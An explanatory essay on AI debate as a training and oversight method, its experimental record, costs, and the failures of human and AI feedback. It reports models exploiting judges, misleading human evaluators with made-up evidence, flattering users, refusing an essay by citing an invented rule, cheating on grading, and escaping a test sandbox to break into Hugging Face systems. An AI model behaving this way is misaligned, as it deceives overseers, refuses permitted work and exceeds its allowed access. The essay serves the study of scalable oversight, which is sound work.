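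Human judges may get more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but didn't improve when they heard from a single consultant instead.

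The AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and the effect on them varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the fall. Carro and colleagues tested only judging, and people who end up right 58% of the time are still unreliable judges. Even so, the mixed results for AI judges are a problem for developers, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply and AI judges would have to give most of them.

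### What happens under pressure

Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so a protocol can look good with finished models but fail when models are trained with it. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied some of this pressure without changing any model's parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some experiments 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results, and the researchers made winning solutions more likely to be chosen.

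The method simulates drawing $n$ solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. If $N$ solutions are in the pool and a solution ranks $k$th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw, and the bottom half together have about a 0.1% chance. The critic chooses in the same way but prefers critiques that lower the proposer's score. The researchers could strengthen the proposer and critic separately by changing the number of draws for each.

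On programming problems, solutions selected to please the judge won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy, and choosing the strongest critiques added almost nothing further. A rebuttal round helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

This challenges the case for debate as a training method. If an ordinary critic provides nearly all the benefit, a developer could prompt a model to criticize answers without ever rewarding it for winning. But Arcadia Alignment calls its result on strengthening the critic inconclusive. The main analysis used 28 questions, and the debaters had no hidden space to reason in. Selecting from ten samples is also weaker than reinforcement learning and, unlike training, can't find a trick that works on the judge across many different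 questions.

Reinforcement learning did expose such weaknesses in a project by Wells and colleagues (2026), which trained proposers and critics on mathematics with a weaker AI as the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's answers became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with unfounded objections. The model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

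Answers could improve while the verdicts got worse because training favors right answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 84% of the time. Later, the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct just 42% of the time. Right answers still receive 0.2 more reward on average than wrong ones, down from 0.5, so training still favors them, though less strongly. If the critic drove both acceptance rates to zero, the proposer would learn nothing.

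### Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs

In August 2026 Google DeepMind published the strongest evidence so far that debate can work as a training method. It trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below the judge's score and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises it.

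They compared three sources of reward. With AI feedback, the judge saw only the model's solution. With debate, it also saw a critique by the same model in a different role. Verifiable rewards, based on known answers, gave an approximate ceiling on what a judge could achieve. In the other two conditions, the researchers used those answers only to measure progress.

For each solution, the judge voted eight times, and the proposer and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. Training updated both roles together, so the critic kept adapting to the proposer's new solutions.

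To see whether the model was exploiting the judge, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 700 of those and 50 of the 250 wrong ones, it scores 0.73. If it later accepts 740 right answers and 200 wrong ones, its score drops to 0.34, although 79% of its verdicts are still correct.

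With AI feedback, this score fell steadily. The model learned to write solutions that the judge accepted even when they were wrong, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and the model kept most of its accuracy.

The best accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with AI feedback and 77.3% with verifiable rewards. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between AI feedback and the ceiling:

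$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

The 45% is a share of a small gap, as debate added about two percentage points, or 21 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. The ceiling comes from a single run, while debate had four runs and AI feedback had three. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

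They consider the stability more important than the higher peak, which seems right. Picking a model at its peak requires known answers, and a developer who had those for every task could train on them directly. Without them, the developer might keep training with AI feedback past the peak, seeing only that the reward is rising. Debate's stability makes that mistake less harmful.

However, debate needed restrictions to work. In early runs without length limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer text. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalized critiques that went over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic still sometimes gained an advantage. Such limits also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The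 researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. A critique helped this judge, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, nearly to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal had given the stronger judge no advantage. The improvement with the weaker judge is one of the few experimental signs that extra rounds can make up for a weak judge, although the critiques and rebuttals in these runs relied heavily on persuasion unrelated to the mathematics.

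The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as before. AI feedback also overcame it, so the benefit isn't specific to debate. The researchers regard this as a mild test that doesn't show what would happen with a model that had learned to deceive.

Simpler fixes didn't work as well. Having the judge compare two solutions, as human raters do in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than having it judge one at a time. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary experiments, fixed critics did no better than AI feedback alone, which conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is nearly enough. This may be because reinforcement learning gives the proposer much more time to discover what a fixed critic misses, but neither group has settled the question.

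*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists several further limitations. Mathematics has clear answers, and persuasive nonsense may be harder to spot in subjects that don't. The study checked only final answers, so it could have missed bad reasoning that led to a right one. Checking only answers also made the judge's work harder than debate theory intends, because a judge who spotted a flawed step might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. The judge and the trained model came from the same family, so the setup differed from one in which a person supervises a superhuman system. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak accuracy, and the researchers don't fully understand why that peak fell short of the ceiling.

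### What developers could reasonably have concluded

In 2020, developers had almost no experimental evidence to justify using debate. The original proposal included experiments in which debaters revealed information about images to a limited judge, and OpenAI had found a serious problem in debates between people. No published result suggested that language models could debate well enough to train each other. The reasonable conclusion was that debate needed more research.

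By the end of 2023, the case for debate was only a little better. Two studies had found no benefit for human readers, and one had found a benefit with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Anthropic had a working training setup for short debates about hidden passages. By contrast, raters had already judged GPT-3's responses much better after RLHF. A company choosing a method for its next product didn't need a theory of debate to choose RLHF. The 2024 studies gave more reason to research debate, but OpenAI's CriticGPT team could still fairly object that the positive results depended on toy tasks.

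In late 2026, a developer could no longer reasonably say that debate had failed in training, because Google DeepMind had shown that it could slow reward hacking with a capable model and realistic reinforcement learning. But the gain was two points in mathematics, where developers can already use verifiable rewards. That justifies a larger trial on work such as research reports or summaries of long documents, where developers already depend on AI judges, but not rebuilding production training. The result was only a few months old, so the lack of known adoption by October is weak evidence of how developers responded.

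Weak results therefore explain well why debate stayed out of production training before 2025. It is harder to show that strong results would have led to adoption, because nobody had them. The nearest comparison is CriticGPT, which OpenAI planned to integrate into its labeling after good test results. That suggests at least one developer was ready to adopt a method after measuring an improvement, although giving raters a critic is a much smaller change than debate training.

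The weak results may also have been partly due to developers' lack of interest. Arnesen and colleagues were university researchers training a model with 8 billion parameters. A developer that had made debate a priority could have used larger models and more realistic tasks, and made many more attempts to balance the game. The published record doesn't show whether debate was hard to make work or whether few people with enough resources had seriously tried it.

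### Weak models or a deeper problem?

There is good evidence that models were too weak, at least at first. Anthropic's earliest debaters couldn't sustain an exchange, and GPT-4 repeated its quotations. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges who picked the wrong answer did so most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued badly. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time when skilled people debated and 78% of the time when GPT-4 did, though the study couldn't rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

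Claude Opus 4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but its debates still didn't reliably help AI judges. Google DeepMind found a similar problem when it used known answers to train a critic. The critic learned fairly well to recognize wrong solutions, but it improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or may have changed too rarely, for the critic to learn much.

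Judges' systematic errors were a problem in practice as well as in theory, and models learned to exploit them during training. But word limits were enough to make debate useful in Google DeepMind's runs without any prior proof that they would work, so the missing theory did not make the method unworkable.

Training may have come closer to a stable solution than the theory guarantees. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Both improved at first, then seemed to level off by about 40% of the way through, with no clear sign of their strategies cycling. But accuracy was still below the ceiling, which suggests they hadn't reached optimal play.

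Neither Michael and colleagues' debates between people nor Google DeepMind's debates could show whether training would produce the obfuscated arguments that stopped OpenAI's researchers in 2020. Among the errors that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46%, and only 4% involved a debate that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow. But an obfuscated argument needs many steps in which to hide a flaw, and a question about a short story rarely needs a long chain of reasoning. Google DeepMind's debates were also short, consisting of a solution, one short critique and sometimes a rebuttal. Models may now be strong enough for longer debates, but these experiments didn't test that.

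## What debate costs compared with its rivals

Longer debates would also cost more. Even a short debate makes training more expensive because the models write more text for each example, training takes more steps, engineers have a harder system to build and tune, and people may have to spend time judging arguments. If cost kept debate out of production, at least one developer would have adopted it if it had been cheaper.

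Debate doesn't have to make the finished model more expensive to use. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind researchers explain that at deployment they use only the proposer's first answer, without the critic or any rebuttal. The developer then pays for one answer per question, as with RLHF.

Developers pay for long reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for debate training once. Epoch AI, a research group, discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of these longer outputs.

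### Text per training example

Suppose each debater reasons privately for 10,000 tokens before every turn. The visible answer takes 1,000 tokens, and each critique or rebuttal takes 200. The judge gives eight verdicts of 1,000 tokens each. The number of verdicts comes from Google DeepMind's study, and 200 tokens is about 150 words, the study's longest limit for a critique or rebuttal. The other token counts are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

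| Setup | Debaters' tokens | Judge's tokens | Total | Ratio to one answer with eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, one verdict | 11,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.6 |
| Answer, eight verdicts | 11,000 | 8,000 | 19,000 | 1.0 |
| Answer and critique, eight verdicts | 21,200 | 8,000 | 29,200 | 1.5 |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal, eight verdicts | 31,400 | 8,000 | 39,400 | 2.1 |

The two debates take 2.4 and 3.3 times as much compute as an answer that gets only one verdict. But the extra verdicts aren't specific to debate, since they also make AI feedback less noisy, and Google DeepMind used eight in both conditions.

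The critic's private reasoning has the largest effect on these ratios. If the critic reasoned for only 1,000 tokens, a critique would add 6% to the total instead of 54%. Shortening the visible critique saves almost nothing. The judge is usually a smaller model, and if its tokens cost a tenth as much as the debaters', the ratios rise to 1.9 and 2.7, because the debaters then account for nearly all of the cost.

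On agent tasks, a critique can be short compared with the attempt it reviews. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training the company's latest models, each attempt at a task took roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. A critic that wrote 10,200 tokens about a 130,000-token attempt would add only about 8% to the tokens generated. But it would also have to read the attempt, and a thorough critic might run the code itself, which could take nearly as long as the original work.

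The table leaves out the training needed for the critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the system chose at random, for each question, whether to train the proposer or the critic. To train the proposer, the model wrote several answers and one critique of each. To train the critic, it wrote one answer and several critiques of it. About half of each batch therefore taught the model to write critiques, which users of the finished model never see.

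With eight responses per group, another assumption, one group for the proposer and one for the critic produce eight answers that the proposer learns from. The average cost of each is

$$\frac{8\times 29{,}200 \;+\; 11{,}000 + 8\times 18{,}200}{8} \approx 48{,}800 \text{ tokens}$$

The 18,200 tokens cover one critique and its eight verdicts. AI feedback uses 19,000 tokens for each answer, so debate uses about 2.6 times as many tokens for the same amount of practice at answering.

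A developer could avoid the second group by using a fixed critic, which brings the ratio back to 1.5, but Google DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment got conflicting results on whether a fixed critic is enough. If the aim is only to get a better verdict, leaving out rebuttals is a safer way to reduce computation, since one critique gave most of the benefit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On programming problems, a second advocate for the answer worked less well than a critic, so debate's advantage there didn't come just from using more computation.

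### Extra steps and harder engineering

Google DeepMind also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the model's parameters, and lowering it kept training stable while both players were changing. Debate took more steps to reach its peak accuracy, partly because of the lower learning rate and partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer.

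Training at a quarter of the learning rate could take four times as many steps, though it won't necessarily. If it does, debate would cost about 10 times as much as AI feedback in the worked example (2.6 times 4). A developer planning a first run might therefore budget for 2.6 to 10 times the cost of AI feedback.

A developer can handle the extra text by spending more on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, because many GPUs can generate answers and critiques at the same time. Extra training steps, however, delay the release even for a company with plenty of GPUs. Steps mostly have to happen in order, because each one starts from the model that earlier steps produced.

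The Google DeepMind researchers also list engineering problems. One model played both roles, and learning one role may have interfered with learning the other. Using two models would avoid this but double the memory. Debate also made the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general. For example, the researchers found the word limits on critiques by trial and error.

Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few training runs. The Tülu 3 team, which documented its recipe openly, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model before settling on the final recipe. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training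 runs.

A developer would therefore pay much of debate's cost before knowing whether debate improves the model. OpenAI's CriticGPT team had already skipped its ideal experiment because of a smaller cost of the same kind.

Missing theory adds to this cost. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, theory for post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is underdeveloped, so the team had to run multiple experiments to find good settings. Debate has more settings to search because it has two players to balance. But the theory needed here differs from the guarantees debate researchers have been proving. A proof that honest answers win at equilibrium doesn't help an engineer choose a learning rate or a word limit for the critic.

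### Why $500 a question isn't the price of training

Arcadia Alignment reported that the search in its debate experiment cost about $500 per question, one of the few published dollar figures for such experiments. At that price, training on thousands of questions seems unaffordable.

Nearly all of that money paid for branches that a training run wouldn't explore. The full tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per question, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. Having the full tree let the researchers vary each debater's strength without generating new text. Judging all the results with a smaller open model added only about $3.

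An ordinary debate follows one path through the tree: an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. At about one cent per call, the three calls cost about three cents, so $500 would buy about 17,500 debates. Training would use a handful of debates per question and then update the model.

A real training debate would cost more than three cents, however. The researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, and they never paid to update a model's parameters. Their method was meant to compare debate formats cheaply before a training run. At three cents a debate, the main set of 28 questions costs about $14,000, which a research group can easily afford.

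### Paying people to judge

Human judgment was already expensive enough to limit RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons because of the cost, even though several labels for each would have shown where contractors disagreed.

Having people judge every debate would take an impossible amount of time. Xiaomi's models made about 25,000 attempts in each training step. At five minutes per attempt, one person would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to judge a single step. Google DeepMind's researchers call fast human judgment "hopelessly impractical" for tasks where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models give the verdicts.

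With a reward model, as in RLHF, people would have to judge only a sample of the debates. OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. Judging that many debates would cost about $140,000 at five minutes each and $50 an hour, or $6.6 million if a lawyer spent half an hour on each at $400 an hour.

Debate is meant for the second kind of task, so human judging could become a serious expense. But a good debate should let a lawyer check the same answer faster than they could without a critic's help. Human judging therefore makes debate expensive compared with AI feedback, but not necessarily compared with having experts check the answers alone.

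### What developers already pay for

In 2022, RLHF took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. Training the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations took 4.9, and its reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of pretraining. A debate version that needed 10 times as much computation as RLHF would still have used less than a fifth of what OpenAI had already used for pretraining.

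Reinforcement learning has since come to account for a much larger share of training computation. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to split a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, but commercial developers have gone further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model whose post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model.

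The same multiple therefore has very different consequences for the total, meaning pretraining and reinforcement learning together:

| Model | Computation for reinforcement learning | Increase in total at 2.6 times the cost | Increase in total at 10 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.6% of pretraining | 3% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | 6% | 33% |
| Best split for a 680-million-parameter model | 28% of the total | 45% | 252% |
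| Composer 1.5, treating all post-training as reinforcement learning | More than half of the total | More than 80% | More than 450% |

For the first three models, spending would increase more than computation. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating text. The same number of calculations therefore costs more in reinforcement learning.

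Computing cost is a weak explanation for the early years, because a 3% or even 15% increase wouldn't have stopped a company that expected a much better model. It is more plausible now, because growth in post-training (training after pretraining) has made debate more expensive, but that growth also shows how much developers will spend on post-training. Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and put 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5 into reinforcement learning and other training on top of an open model. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the improvements came from post-training.

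Xiaomi gives unusually direct figures for its spending on reinforcement learning, which was $2.6 million for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. For the larger model, 43.8% of the money went to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the model and 12.7% to grading. Debate, at 2.6 to 10 times the price, would have raised the cost of the larger run to about $7 million to $26 million. For long agent tasks, the lower figure or perhaps even less is more likely, unless the critic works for as long as the model it criticizes.

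The 12.7% is the closest any of these budgets comes to paying for a debate. Xiaomi could already test its models' code automatically, but it spent about $330,000 on further grading. For most coding tasks, a grading agent compared the 16 attempts at each task by reading the code and running extra tests where useful, then ranked the solutions that had passed. Xiaomi also compared training with and without this grading on a smaller scale. Without it, the attempts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made further improvement difficult. With it, the model kept improving and wrote code that was easier to maintain.

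Xiaomi also ran a separate agent that searched the training tasks for ways to cheat. Engineers closed the loopholes it found and ran it again until it found no more. The company was therefore willing to accept the expense and complexity of using several models in different roles, including one that looks for weaknesses, though it didn't make them argue before a judge.

Each of these purchases brought a gain the developer could see. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million and raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6, with the score rising steadily as spending increased. Debate's gain of about two points came in competition mathematics, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a manager with another $4 million would have good reason to spend it on more ordinary reinforcement learning rather than debate, because past spending there has brought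 clear improvement.

Cost doesn't explain why developers haven't at least run large trials. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used 100,000 GPU-hours on one research run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate in *Olmo 3*, that is about $200,000. A debate run of similar size might cost $500,000 to $2 million, not counting the experiments needed to prepare for it. A leading developer could afford this if it considered debate promising. In 2023, Anthropic's biggest bottleneck was a shortage of suitable tasks, not computing power.

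### How competition raises the cost

Irving told 80,000 Hours that during a temporary pause, developers might be able to use methods that are "2–10x slower" than the alternatives. He thinks the methods that succeed at alignment may well be slower and more expensive than those that fail, and that they would be hard to adopt in a race between developers. This problem would apply to debate, but he was talking about safety methods in general and gave the range as an example, so its similarity to the estimate for debate is a coincidence.

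After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Lambert. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extension cost about $226,000. If debate needed four times as many steps, the same extension would take 84 days. The extra computation would be affordable, but a competitor could release a better model in the extra nine weeks.

Even under competition, developers accept long training runs that produce a model customers prefer, because a company that skips the training falls behind. They face much more pressure to skip a slow method whose main benefit is preventing rare or future failures. A developer that adopts it loses time, while a competitor that doesn't may suffer no visible harm for years. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind by using the slower method. Irving thinks even a little pressure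 from governments to coordinate could be enough.

If debate clearly improved a product, its cost would be easy to recover. If debate made Xiaomi's larger run cost 2.6 times as much, it would add $4.2 million, which is less than half a cent per answer over a billion answers. Having a critic check each of those answers when it is used would cost about $9.5 million at Arcadia Alignment's price per call, even if the critic did no private reasoning. Debate could also save money if it prevented a failed run, since a developer that finds its model has learned to fool the judge may have to repeat the training.

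A lower price alone probably wouldn't have brought debate into production training. Early models argued too poorly for debate to be worth much, even if it had been cheap, and in mathematics developers can use verifiable rewards instead. Price could matter more for research reports and other work that AI judges already grade. A large gain on such work could justify paying several times as much for training, but a gain of two points probably wouldn't, especially if it delayed a release by two months.

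## Whether human feedback had visibly failed, and what developers did when it did

According to the last of the five explanations, developers would have turned to debate if they had seen RLHF plainly failing on tasks that people can't judge, but they saw no such failure.

Failures of this kind are hard to see because people who can't judge the work usually can't tell that training has made it worse. They need other evidence, such as an answer key or harm that shows up later. If everybody notices a failure within days, people were able to judge the work, and a simpler remedy than debate may be enough.

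### Raters' mistakes before 2025

From 2022 to 2024, raters could probably judge most of what they saw, since InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming. Code was harder to judge, and OpenAI built CriticGPT to help its raters, but the company still had a product that people liked.

The best evidence of a hidden failure from this period is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Three of the researchers worked at Anthropic, including Akbir Khan and Samuel Bowman, who had also worked on debate. To test whether ordinary RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, the team chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a small model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a different small model wrote programs for difficult coding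 problems, each with about 34 tests.

For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests, and 0 to the rest.

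Thirty-five readers hired through the freelance site Upwork then evaluated the answers. They had three minutes for each one and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, and they had ten minutes for each one and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether they were judging the model's work from before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
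|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference comes from how convincing the wrong answers were. After RLHF on judgments of similar arguments, readers did worse than chance.

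Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. Model-written programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

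Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Agreement among evaluators didn't reliably show that they were right either, since their verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth.

This is close to the failure that debate is supposed to prevent. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement of 6 to 14 points. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples might also miss the problem, because they are human too. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and the readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Many readers may have lacked time rather than ability, and a developer could fix that by paying for longer reviews.

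Developers plausibly saw no pressing need for debate during these years. But by September 2024 some people at Anthropic knew about both the problem and the proposed remedy, and no known adoption followed. The explanation therefore works only if a failure has to be visible to the people who decide how to train products, not just to researchers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 human feedback failed visibly in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

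OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, to the several that OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weighting can do this. Suppose a flattering response scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user feedback, which has weight $w$ in the total. Training favors flattery when

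$$3w > 2(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.4$$

The honest response scores 0.25 points higher at a weight of 35%, but the flattering one scores higher by the same amount at 45%, so training then pushes the model toward flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own model specification has a section against sycophancy.

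The update was a failure of human feedback, since people's ratings had rewarded behavior OpenAI didn't want. But people could judge the behavior once they saw enough of it, and OpenAI knew within two days that something was wrong. Debate wouldn't have been an obvious remedy. A critic could have objected that praising a bad plan doesn't help the user, but if that user had been the judge, the critic would have been arguing against praise the judge enjoyed.

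OpenAI chose more direct fixes. It added tests for sycophancy, decided that bad behavior could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and promised to take its hands-on testers more seriously. It also planned to adjust its training and ChatGPT's standing instructions. Its detailed account of the failure doesn't mention debate.

### Models that fooled AI judges

By 2026 developers relied on AI judges for many tasks that no program could check, and some hoped that judges would be harder to fool if they reasoned before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, instead of human raters, and treated the scores it gave responses, from 0 to 9, as the true preferences. They trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores, then used the judges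 to train other small models on everyday requests.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed in the usual way: the models in training learned to get nearly the maximum score from the judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Someone who saw only these scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

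The researchers then read the responses. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in more than 100 responses that the researchers read. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn against this trick, but it still gave such responses high scores. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

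Liu and colleagues also gave a rubric, a written list of criteria for each request, to the judges that didn't reason. On fixed examples, this raised a trained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Models trained with the rubric-guided judge still learned to exploit it.

Anyone could see this failure without an answer key, because the model clearly hadn't written the essay. But it was a failure of AI feedback in a research run with small models, so it is weak evidence about whether developers had lost confidence in human raters. It is also mixed evidence for debate. A critic could tell the judge that the rule doesn't exist, and a specific objection is easier to use than a general warning. But a judge that ignored a warning about this very trick might also ignore the critic.

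### Cheating on software tasks

The most alarming failure came from training in which automated checks, not people, supplied much of the reward. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that training may have encouraged this behavior. During one training run, models increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced what they had learned.

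One model, asked to recreate a software package, found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that rewarding such methods can make models more likely to use them.

Tasks with no honest solution make this worse. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task whose tests are broken, so that no honest program can pass. Fifteen attempts are honest and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used compares each attempt's reward $r$ with the others in its group:

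$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The mean here is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The only training signal from this group is an advantage of about 3.9 for the cheating attempt, which makes it much more likely, and about −0.26 for each honest attempt, which makes it slightly less likely.

Customers may rarely see this kind of cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on tests and benchmarks, but it was no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It misbehaved more widely when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. If other models behave the same way, their developers will learn of such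 problems mainly from tests and incidents, and will feel less commercial pressure to fix them than OpenAI felt over flattery.

### What developers used instead of debate

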